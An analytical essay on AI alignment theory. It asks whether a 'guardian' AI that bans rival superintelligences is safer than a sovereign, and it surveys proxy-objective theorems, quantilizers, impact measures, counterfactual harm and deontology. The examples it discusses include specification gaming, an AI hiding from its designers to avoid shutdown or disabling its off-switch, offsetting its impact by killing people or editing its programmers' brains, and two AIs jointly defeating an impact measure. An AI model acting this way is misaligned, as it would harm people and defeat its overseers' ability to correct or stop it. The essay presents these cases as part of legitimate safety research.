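A team that could instil any goal would still have to decide how much of what people value the goal can safely leave out. Yudkowsky's fragility thesis is that one omission can ruin almost everything, and he supported it with imagined minds. Researchers have since proved theorems about simplified worlds in which a machine pursues an incomplete goal. The proofs help show which assumptions lead to disaster and whether a guardian has to satisfy them.

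### How a machine spends what its goal omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world by L attributes. People's utility U goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

The makers cannot list everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy objective, a stated goal that stands in for what people want. The proxy includes only J of the L attributes (J < L), and it increases with each attribute it includes. The machine then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

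If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly to raise a mentioned attribute, so the state would not be final.

This need not be terrible, because the floors might be high enough to be acceptable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is terrible, which is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, the machine will push utility below any given level. If the condition fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxies while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

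Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition is true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility that people gain when the machine spends one more unit of resources on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute and C measures how much of the available resources the world is using. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the machine eventually takes resources from something people badly lack and puts them into something they already have plenty of.

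The paper's example is a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and this happens whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes. Because utility can rise before it falls, good early results are weak evidence that a goal is safe.

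The theorem applies to any goal that leaves something out, whether it belongs to a sovereign and covers 99 of 100 attributes or belongs to a guardian and covers one. But the theorem also assumes that the machine always gains from more of what its goal mentions, so it does not apply to every guardian. Dalrymple's features stop at zero, which breaks that assumption unless the guardian keeps trying to make violations less probable.

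### An example with four goods

Suppose that four goods (security, health, freedom and friendship) share 4 units of resources, and that utility is the sum of their natural logarithms:

U = ln(security) + ln(health) + ln(freedom) + ln(friendship)

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns and falls without limit as the amount of a good approaches zero. The best division is one unit of each good, which gives a utility of 0. At the start, security has 0.4 units and the other goods have 1.2 each. When a machine depletes a good, it leaves 0.01 units.

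| What the machine does | Security | Health, freedom, friendship | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.2 each | −0.37 |
| Guardian raises security to 0.8 and takes equally from the rest | 0.8 | 1.07 each | −0.03 |
| Sovereign pursues all four goods | 1 | 1 each | 0 |
| Sovereign omits friendship | 1.33 | 1.33, 1.33, 0.01 | −3.75 |
| Guardian maximises security | 3.97 | 0.01 each | −12.4 |
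| Guardian stops at 0.8 but strips the rest | 0.8 | 0.01 each | −14.0 |
| Sovereign omits friendship but must leave it at 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.93, 0.93, 1.2 | −0.02 |

The guardian that stops at 0.8 and takes equally from the other goods does nearly as well as the perfect sovereign, although its goal includes only one of the four goods. It is safe because its goal has an upper limit and because it takes no more from the other goods than it needs, not because its goal lists fewer goods. If both machines maximise, the guardian does far worse than the sovereign whose goal omits friendship, because it has three goods to strip instead of one.

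The guardian needs both to stop at 0.8 and to be careful with everything else. One that stops at 0.8 but is careless gets the worst result in the table. It gains nothing from the damage it does, but its goal doesn't penalize the damage either. An incomplete sovereign that leaves friendship alone does about as well as the careful guardian, so restraint helps it just as much.

The limits can be approximate. If the guardian takes equally from the other goods, any stopping point between 0.4 and about 1.8 units leaves people better off than before. But if it stops at 0.8 and takes only from friendship, utility is still −0.08. The makers mainly have to prevent any one good from collapsing, which is much easier than finding the ideal balance.

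These numbers depend on the starting point. Security was the scarcest good, so an extra unit of it was worth about three times as much as an extra unit of any other good. If all four goods had started at one unit, any guardian that raised security would have made people worse off. The example therefore supports a guardian only if people are dangerously short of protection, which the guardian's supporters believe.

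### Leaving the rest alone, and changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to let the machine change the attributes in its goal but require it to leave every other attribute of the world unchanged. If the proxy also values the attributes it includes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain in utility. They warn that this is hard to build, because the machine has to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Whether makers can define "change nothing else" without first listing what people value is a separate dispute.

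In the example with four goods, this remedy helps the sovereign, which has the longer list, more than the guardian. All 4 units are in use from the start, so a guardian that may not touch health, freedom or friendship can never raise security, and utility stays at −0.37. The sovereign that omits friendship can still move resources from health and freedom to security. For the guardian to raise security, its makers have to let it take resources from the other goods, as with the one-rule guardian, so they have to judge how much those goods matter.

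The other remedy is for people to keep changing the goal. At regular intervals they inspect the world and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because between inspections the machine could ruin an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe choice then is to switch the machine off at once.

People can do better if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react. They should then name the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones they currently need most, and revise the list as those needs change. In the four-goods world, a list containing only security is right until security reaches one unit, after which keeping that list does harm. This resembles Goertzel's case for a guardian with a fixed term, but it assumes that the guardian will let people change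 its goal.

With both remedies together, the machine can reach the best possible state even if its list has only two attributes at a time. People repeatedly name the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the machine moves resources from the lowest to the highest while leaving everything else alone. To do this, people have to know how much each attribute currently matters to them, including the ones they leave off the list.

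### Goals that mention everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a sovereign's makers can't avoid the theorem just by leaving nothing out. A proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want, a point they credit to Neth, a reviewer of the earlier work.

In one of their models, the AI cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each attribute, but it makes different trade-offs. If the set of possible worlds is bounded, there is always some AI of this kind that prefers a state at least as bad as the one people like least among the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For example, a restaurant's AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

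The same can happen with the four goods. Suppose a sovereign adds up the amounts themselves instead of their logarithms, and counts a unit of security as worth 1 per cent more than a unit of anything else. Its goal includes all four goods but leaves out diminishing returns, so it puts everything it can into security and ends at −12.4, the same as the guardian that maximises security. Other errors do much less harm. A sovereign that uses logarithms but gives friendship half its proper weight ends at −0.16.

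Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could catch a bad goal. In their set-up, researchers train an AI, check that its values are close enough to human values, and release it. Its power then grows without limit, so it ends up in the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if this brings human value down to its lowest level, regardless of the starting point and how the AI optimises.

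The simplest case is a railway junction with two trains and four possible outcomes. People give 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the outcomes in which one of them turns, and 0 to a crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but gives the crash 1.0 will choose the crash. If people regard no state as perfect, one error of this kind is always enough to make the AI choose the outcome it has misjudged.

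The result is more favourable if people give many states a perfect value of 1. The AI's scale also ends at 1, so it can't rate a disaster above a perfect state that it rates correctly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 possible states are perfect and people distinguish at least three levels of value. A catastrophic AI must then be wrong about at least 601 states, because it has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overrate a disaster. A fairly loose test would catch that. This seems to help the guardian's makers, who can count a great many states as perfect if they ask only that the world avoid catastrophe. It is a version of the argument that a guardian has a larger target.

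But the protection is easy to lose. An AI that rates all 600 perfect states correctly but also rates one disaster at 1 is not catastrophic by the strict definition, yet it has no reason to prefer the perfect states to the disaster. Or it might rate the perfect states at 0.99 and the disaster at 1. A test that ignores errors as small as 0.01 would count only one mistake, but this AI will aim for the disaster.

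Another of their results extends this to worlds that vary continuously, as the positions of atoms do, and to tests that allow small errors everywhere and large errors in a small share of cases. However strict such a test is, some catastrophic values pass it. They prove this by taking the human values, trimming the extremes slightly and adding a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. A powerful enough AI will head for the spike, even though researchers who test randomly chosen states will almost never land on it.

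None of this shows that such goals are likely. Cross and colleagues say that the goal with the spike is not natural, and that finding the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which goals training tends to produce. So their results can't settle whether a real guardian or a real sovereign is more likely to go wrong. They show that neither a complete list of values nor a high score on random tests is enough for safety when a machine optimizes its goal as far as it can.

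### How much information a goal needs

A guardian's short list has another possible advantage, which is that people may find it easier to agree on. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some artificial, who exchange messages about M objectives. Each agent starts with different beliefs and information. They succeed if, for every objective, their estimates of how well things are going end up within ε of one another, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

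M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

This is true however intelligent the agents are and however they organise the conversation. The formula leaves out a constant, so it can't give how much communication a particular agreement needs, but it shows how the minimum grows. Cutting the list from 300 objectives to 3 makes the minimum a hundred times smaller, and doubling the number of agents makes it four times larger. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small set.

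This favours a guardian, but counting objectives can mislead. In Nayebi's framework, any function that gives each state of the world a score between 0 and 1 can be an objective, so a sovereign's entire goal could count as one. The agents all score a state with the same function but disagree about which state they are in. The bound measures only how hard it is to settle that disagreement, so it leaves out the difficulty of deciding which things are worth having. Agreement also doesn't make a list of objectives safe, since everyone could quickly agree on a rule that lets the machine starve them.

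The number of states that an objective has to distinguish also matters. Nayebi gives a stronger bound for agents who change their beliefs gradually and first work out a common starting point:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits

Here D is the number of possible states of the objective that has the fewest states, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. An objective that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, while one that depends on a hundred has about 10³⁰. Two objectives of the larger kind therefore have a far higher bound than a thousand of the smaller kind. "Nobody may build a superintelligence" might depend on fairly few facts, but "disturb nothing else" depends on an enormous number.

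Agents with limited computing power also have to learn about the world from samples. Nayebi shows that the number of samples they need to find a rare state on which they disagree may grow exponentially with D. He advises concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly. This advice suits a guardian better than a sovereign, because a guardian's rules indicate which cases those are. Nayebi leaves open which small set of objectives would make safety very likely. Dalrymple tries to answer a similar question with his deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

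Another result about information supports the opposite conclusion. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a machine whose fixed goal depends only on outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They count a result as catastrophic if it is well below what the harmless robot achieves and close to what people could expect from the random goal.

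They then measure how many bits of information about people's preferences the makers put into the goal. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable machine causes a catastrophe unless this number is impractically large. This holds whether the makers write the goal in code or the machine learns it from examples of human choices.

Nayebi's result favours a short list because every objective makes agreement harder to reach, but Marklund and colleagues give a reason to worry that a short list contains too little information to be safe. Capping the goal doesn't remove that worry, because when several outcomes satisfy the goal equally well, the machine in their model chooses by a fixed ordering that need not favour leaving things as they are. It could easily end up like the guardian that stopped at 0.8 and stripped everything else.

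Their result does not cover goals defined directly in terms of the machine's actions, such as imitating what a person would do. Some of a guardian's rules could take this form, such as "never cut the power to a hospital". But its main job is to produce an outcome, a world without rival superintelligences, and no list of permitted actions guarantees that.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This supports Goertzel's cap on the nanny's intelligence. But a guardian has to be able to beat any rival, and the theorem doesn't show that the safe level of capability is high enough to do so.

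### Quantilizers

Makers can also limit how hard a machine pursues its goal. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed in a 2016 paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a human would be to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then chooses at random from the top fraction q (the best 10 per cent if q = 0.1). Its choices are better than a typical person's, but it rarely does anything that a person would almost never do.

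The safety guarantee is simple. If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the machine imitated the base distribution. With q = 0.1, that is ten times. The bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to mention. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely to be safe even for someone who can't tell which apple is rotten. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because their results depend on unlimited optimisation.

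For a guardian, the trouble is that its job may require very unusual actions. Suppose that a plan drawn from the base distribution succeeds with probability p and causes a disaster with probability r. A quantilizer that is to succeed every time must set q no higher than p, and with q equal to p the guarantee becomes

probability of disaster ≤ r/p

If one ordinary plan in a hundred succeeds (p) and one in a million is disastrous (r), the risk is at most r/p, or one in 10,000. But hardly any ordinary human plan would stop every rival superintelligence on Earth. If only one in a trillion would, r/p is a million, which doesn't limit the risk at all because no probability can be greater than one. The real risk depends on how many of the successful plans are also disastrous. It might still be small, but the makers would have to find that out some other way.

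Some plans may not appear in the base distribution. A quantilizer based on human behaviour only does things a human might do, so it couldn't use a method of enforcement that only a superintelligence could carry out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that there is no limit to how badly a machine may do if it takes actions missing from the demonstrations. The makers could build a base distribution from something other than human behaviour, but they would need a reason to trust it. *Embedded Agency* leaves open the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

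A guardian also has to make many decisions, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly. Suppose that human inspectors would close a certain chip factory on one day in ten, and that closing it always serves the guardian's goal best. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will close it every day. That makes each closure ten times as likely as it would be with human inspectors, and thirty closures in a row 10³⁰ times as likely. If the makers had it choose a whole month's plan at once, no plan would be more than ten times as likely as it would be with human inspectors. But a guardian that works for two hundred years can't choose all its actions on the first day.

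According to Carey, the guarantee also requires demonstrations that are good enough in the respects that the goal leaves out. If the people the machine learns from often damage something that the goal doesn't mention, a quantilizer may multiply the damage. The guarantee also assumes a limit to how much good the unstated considerations could add. If both the good and the harm they could add are unlimited, imitating the demonstrations is the only strategy that keeps a guarantee.

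He also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a proxy that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the machine that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. These tests are too small to show much about a superintelligence, but they fit the theory that optimising less hard avoids the worst results and gives up some performance.

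*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, does not expect limits on how hard a system optimises to be worthwhile, because of that loss of performance. Such limits weaken all of the system's planning, including the planning that people want. Most machines would do slower or poorer work as a result, but limiting a guardian also creates a safety risk, because it may have to stop a rival whose makers accepted no such limit.

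## Whether harm and side effects can be defined without human values

If makers can't safely limit how hard a guardian works, they might still limit how much it changes the world by using an impact measure that penalises large effects. With a good enough measure, the makers of the one-rule guardian would not have to spell out "disturb nothing else" themselves. This saves work only if the measure can be defined without describing what people care about. Kosoy relied on the claim that it can't when she argued that a sovereign may be easier to specify.

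### Counting what changes

The simplest impact measure, which counts the things an action affects, fails because every action affects everything at least slightly. Twitching a thumb, for example, eventually changes the gravitational pull on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. A machine that modeled these effects would give every action the same maximum score, and a penalty that never varies can't influence its choices. A weak machine in training, with a crude model of the world, would predict that moving a box affects only the box and the shelf, so the penalty could seem to work until the machine learned more physics.

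The makers could measure how far things move instead of counting them. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, show the problem with this using an example from Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a machine's work unbalances the Earth so slightly that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact means the amount of matter moved, killing every human is trivial by comparison. People care enormously about the killing and hardly at all about the orbits, and mass and distance don't explain the difference. Naiff and Goel conclude that a useful measure has to depend on which changes matter to people.

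Chaotic systems cause a related problem. A butterfly's wingbeat may change the weather on another continent a year later, so almost every molecule in the atmosphere will end up somewhere different whatever the machine does. A measure based only on how much has moved therefore gives the machine no reason to avoid steering a hurricane into a city.

### Distance from a world without the machine

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare probabilities instead of positions. They give the machine the goal

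U = u − μR

The term u scores how well the machine does the job. It has an upper limit, so doing the job better can't make up for unlimited damage. R is the penalty for impact and has no upper limit, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The machine calculates R by comparing the future it expects with the one it would expect if it had not been switched on. This comparison makes sense only if the machine might have stayed off, so the "on" signal could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

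The machine describes each future by the answers to billions of ordinary questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of answers, a simple version of the penalty is

R = the largest value of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

The most direct attempt to define "disturb" without values comes from Armstrong and Levinstein. Their idea is that a machine can't take over the world without disturbing the answers to some of a varied set of questions about the world. The makers can therefore choose questions for their variety, even if nobody cares about the answers.

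This approach handles chaos fairly well. In one example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which changes his vote and decides an election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities barely change. A steered hurricane is predictable, so it would count. The drawback is that a machine might freely release a poison as long as it can't foresee whom the poison will hurt.

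The score also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose the list has one question about whether humanity is alive and 100 others whose answers are as random as coin tosses. A machine that kills everyone changes the first answer for certain, but any complete set of answers has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ with or without the machine, so R is no more than about 10⁻³⁰. Adding up all the differences in probability would give the killing the maximum score, but it would give the same score to lighting a single lamp, if the lamp is on the list and would certainly have stayed dark. Armstrong and Levinstein expected that "softer" versions of their formula could work and offered several other measures, but makers who want to distinguish extinction from lighting a lamp have to decide how much each answer counts.

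Any measure of this kind rewards a machine for returning the world to how it would have been if the machine had stayed off. If the machine cures cancer, fewer people die, so it can reduce its impact by killing as many people as the cure saved. It could also edit its programmers' brains so that they behave as they would have without it. In a more extreme case, it spreads through the galaxy to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected place.

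Two machines can also defeat the measure together. Suppose each would take over the whole job if the other failed. Each one's measured impact is then zero, because the same things would have happened without it, even if their combined impact is large. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of this in an example where an asteroid is heading for Earth, and one AI gives the horizontal aim of a laser while another gives the vertical aim. Each AI is designed to have a low impact only on the assumption that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss anyway. So both give correct answers and the laser hits, but neither has a reason to include anything dangerous in its answer. The method fails if the AIs can move around and detect each other, as a guardian policing the world would, because each would then have to act on an assumption that its own observations contradict.

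The makers still have to choose μ. They could start with μ so high that the machine does nothing, then lower it in steps until the machine becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the machine might do nothing for a million steps and then do something dangerous at the next, with no safe, useful setting in between.

### Preserving what the machine could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) ignores the state of the world and measures what the machine would be able to achieve in it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a factory robot with a badly written goal. If it breaks an expensive machine, it can no longer make many kinds of widget, probably including the kind its designers really wanted. A robot that keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals is therefore likely to keep them open for the correct goal too, even if nobody has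 told it what that is. Its penalty for taking action a in situation s is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the robot could pursue the i-th extra goal after taking action a in state s. The robot maximises its reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale, where the scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing) over all the extra goals and λ sets how cautious the robot is.

AUP makes a new comparison at every step, which removes one incentive to offset. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to disposal. If it were penalised for differences from a world in which it had never acted, it would save the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away to reduce the penalty. AUP instead compares the robot's action with doing nothing from now on, so leaving the saved vase alone incurs no penalty. AUP also penalises gains in ability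 as well as losses. A robot that expects its designers to switch it off can gain ability by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in grid worlds where a robot could, for example, jam a crate in a corner or bump into a person on its way to a goal. They generated the extra goals at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. This is good evidence that a machine can avoid some side effects without a list of them. But the worlds were tiny, with five possible moves and at most twenty steps. The basic version of AUP also failed a test in which the robot could disable its off-switch, because this version compared outcomes only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect.

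Outside a gridworld, doing nothing can cause harm. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car in the middle of a bend, which crashes if it stops steering. A guardian that had taken over the cooling of a nuclear reactor would be in the same position.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP preserves the machine's own abilities rather than protecting the people its actions affect. A guardian that could rebuild any town in an afternoon would lose almost no ability by demolishing one, and the formula would not count the residents' memories of the place. AUP also doesn't count abilities that the machine gives to something else. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which the machine builds a second machine that it doesn't control, and the second machine gathers the power. That second machine might be the kind of rival a guardian exists to prevent.

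### Why a guardian is the worst case

Unlike the burrito machine, a guardian can't do its job without changing the course of history. Suppose that without a guardian there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence that kills everyone this century. Armstrong and Levinstein's machine is penalised for making the future differ from the one without it. If it stops the rival superintelligence, it changes the answer to almost every question on the list, which raises the penalty. It can reduce the penalty by letting the rival appear, or by stopping the rival and then offsetting that change, as in the cancer cure example, by killing everyone itself with a probability of 60 per cent.

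AUP also discourages a guardian from doing its job. Suppose the guardian has ten extra goals and could achieve each to a level of 0.9 if it stops the rival today, but only 0.1 if it does nothing and the rival takes over. The penalty for stopping the rival is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the scale is 10 × 0.1 = 1. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the guardian loses about 5.4 points to get a reward of 1, so it does nothing. With λ below one eighth it acts, but cutting the laboratory's power and killing the staff receive much the same penalty, because both leave the guardian with much the same abilities. Counting only losses, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) does, would remove the penalty for stopping the rival. It would also remove the penalty for resisting shutdown, which is why Turner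 and colleagues count gains.

The obvious fix is to exempt the effect the makers want. Armstrong and Levinstein show how this could work for a machine that picks one stock out of a thousand. The makers agree to announce, a year later, whether its pick was the best. The machine must then make the world resemble one in which a random pick happened to be the best, which is unusual but harmless. By the same method, a guardian would make the world resemble one in which it was never switched on and nobody built a rival anyway. But in many such worlds, nobody built a rival because a nuclear war or a plague ended AI research, or so it may turn out, so a guardian that caused a plague could score well. The makers could tell it to imitate only worlds without rivals, wars or plagues, but then they are writing a list of prohibitions again.

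Designers also have to decide which of a task's effects to exempt. If a machine paints every car pink, its makers want people to notice, but they don't want the paint to be made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are done. Both effects follow from the finished task, and the clearest difference between them is that people mind only one. A guardian's ban would likewise put chip designers out of work, weaken some armies and delay medical discoveries. A formula can measure how large these effects are, but it can't determine which of them people should accept as part of the job.

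Turner lists further doubts in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, including that competition leads developers to skimp on safety measures that add costs. A guardian is less exposed to this problem than other machines because it has no competitors once its ban works. Only its makers face the pressure, and only before launch.

### Harm compared with what

The makers could stop trying to measure change in general and forbid only harm. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson made this precise for AI systems in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), which measures harm against what would have happened under a default action. Roughly,

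harm = the expected value of max(0, W_default − W_actual)

where W is how well things go for the person. The maximum keeps harm and benefit apart, so making one person happier does not cancel an injury to another.

The amount of harm depends on the default outcome used for comparison. Suppose a guardian closes a laboratory, and an engineer who worked there ends up with a wellbeing of 6. If her project would otherwise have continued harmlessly, she would have had 8, so the guardian has harmed her by 2. If the project would have killed her and everyone else, she would have had 0, so the guardian has not harmed her. If the right comparison is with a government that closes the laboratory and compensates her, she would have had 7, so the harm is 1. The case for a guardian assumes that the laboratory would otherwise be deadly. On that assumption, the formula counts nothing the guardian does to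 the staff as harm unless it is worse for them than death, so even killing them would not count.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts an act as harmful if it actually caused someone's wellbeing to be below a default level. The makers can then hold the guardian to a standard that doesn't drop whenever the alternative is terrible. For example, the engineer's default might be the income and liberty of an ordinary citizen. But to set that default, the makers have to say what people are entitled to.

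The choice of W, the measure of wellbeing, also depends on human values, but the makers may need to settle only a few of them. Death and torture are severe losses on almost any reasonable measure, so the makers can recognise the worst harms without deciding how much a chip designer is harmed by losing her profession.

### Rule-based morality, extinction and paralysis

Deontological moral theories judge acts mainly by duties and prohibitions rather than by how much good they produce. They already include rules against harm that a guardian could adopt. But D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a powerful AI following a standard version of deontology could favour human extinction.

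Many deontologists think the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. They would not kill one person to save one other, but might kill one to save a million. D'Alessandro derives an argument against having children from this principle:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
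3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of an ordinary life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

The argument does not assume that most lives are bad. An AI that accepted it might just refuse to help anyone have children. But some deontologists hold that an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing a larger one later. If the AI expects people to use it to help create 10²³ future people, it could regard painlessly killing the ten billion people alive today as the lesser wrong. An AI that refused to use force might instead persuade humanity to stop having children.

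The same theories can also leave an AI unable to act. D'Alessandro takes this argument from the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Almost anything an agent does slightly changes when other people conceive children, so different people come to exist, and the agent has helped to cause every harm in their lives. If it does nothing, it only allows people to suffer. Since causing harm is worse than allowing it, the agent should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro accepts C. F. Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act does not raise anyone's risk beforehand. An AI would have to learn the theory with that qualification.

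A guardian with a few explicit rules avoids most of the argument for extinction. D'Alessandro discusses AIs that can judge almost any action in any situation, whereas a ban on rival superintelligences implies nothing about having children. Neither does a rule against crossing people's boundaries, because people who don't yet exist have no boundaries to cross. The danger returns if the makers add a general clause such as "do as little harm as possible over your term". Over two hundred years, the guardian can expect to injure some people who are not yet born, and it could prevent all of those injuries by persuading their would-be parents not to have children.

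Explicit rules give less protection against paralysis. A rule against any act that might kill someone forbids everything. For example, cutting a laboratory's power also darkens a street, where a driver could hit a pedestrian. The makers could instead permit acts whose risk of killing someone is below one in a million. But a guardian that takes a billion actions a year, each just under that limit, would kill about a thousand people a year without breaking the rule. D'Alessandro adds that such a limit gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, even if one option would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

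The guardian's makers can answer that last point by telling it to choose the option with fewer expected deaths. This is a moral position, since some philosophers deny that the number of deaths should decide whom to save. One of their proposals is to toss a coin weighted by the size of each group. If the alternatives were extinction and the death of half the population, that would give humanity only a two-in-three chance of avoiding extinction. Most people would reject that, so the makers need only a small and fairly uncontroversial part of ethics to justify the rule. They need more ethics when the guardian has to weigh deaths against something else, such as a century of strict surveillance.

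D'Alessandro argues that many plausible moral codes are unsafe, but he does not claim that all moral codes are. His argument therefore also gives a sovereign's makers reason for caution if they plan to give it an existing moral theory.

### Whether a rough definition is enough

Attempts to define "disturb" exactly without referring to human values have so far failed, but developers may not need an exact definition. Naiff and Goel grant that a machine with a complete account of human values would know which side effects to avoid, but they think a machine could learn to recognise large impacts from much less than that.

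One reason is that overestimating an impact is fairly safe. A machine that mistakes a harmless change for a large one works less well, but it doesn't hurt anyone. An impact measure can also track things that people don't value in themselves. If the moon disappeared, so much else would change that a machine could safely treat the moon as important without knowing why. People also agree about impact more than about value. Naiff and Goel point out that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree, the machine could use the highest estimate anyone gives.

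Recent work on AI agents mostly relies on human judgement in this way rather than a general formula. Impact measures usually require full knowledge of the state of the world, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this makes them hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in places that nobody can fully observe. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects when testing finished systems, and have less often trained the systems to avoid them. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asks people to compare how well agents repair damage, and one criterion is whether the repair causes new harms such as downtime or legal risk. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the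 shape of the AUP penalty but replaces the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers, and makes the agent more cautious after each failure. These methods suit agents that make many small mistakes, but a guardian's first failure might be too large for anyone to learn from it.

Caution also has a greater downside for a guardian than for other machines, because somebody may build the rival while it holds back. Using the highest estimate of impact makes this problem worse, because the owners of the laboratory will always call its closure a catastrophe, which would in effect give them a veto.

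The makers could avoid this problem by treating enforcement separately. They would list the few drastic things the guardian may do, such as cutting power or destroying advanced chips, and limit how much damage each may cause. A crude, over-cautious measure would cover everything else. To write the list, they would need to know how much people mind those particular acts, including the effects on a hospital on the same power line, but not what people want from life. This is much less than a sovereign's makers need to know, but more than the one-sentence rule seemed to require.

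The guardian could still look for ways around the list. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's rules need not resemble human ethics, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real chance to do something dangerous. It concedes that an AI with long-term goals may search for the nearest harmful plan that its rules fail to block. A guardian has a long-term goal by design, and it would have real chances to do something dangerous every day. Its makers could ask it to refer every large effect to human reviewers. But ten reviewers who each manage 44 checks a day would get through only 440, so they would not reach the one disastrous effect in time if the guardian ranked it thousandth.

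## Whether a guardian must share human values or only understand them

Human reviewers can check only a few of a guardian's decisions, so the guardian has to make most of them itself. Critics think it can't do that well without grasping nearly everything people care about, which could mean either understanding people's values or sharing them. A guardian understands people's values if it can predict what they would want or object to, and shares them if it also wants what they want. It could understand them without sharing them, just as a good poker player understands what an opponent wants and tries to prevent it.

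### One case of enforcement

Suppose the one-rule guardian is in charge, and a drug company is training an AI to design antibiotics. Over one winter, the company triples its electricity use and hires eleven people who used to work on general-purpose AI.

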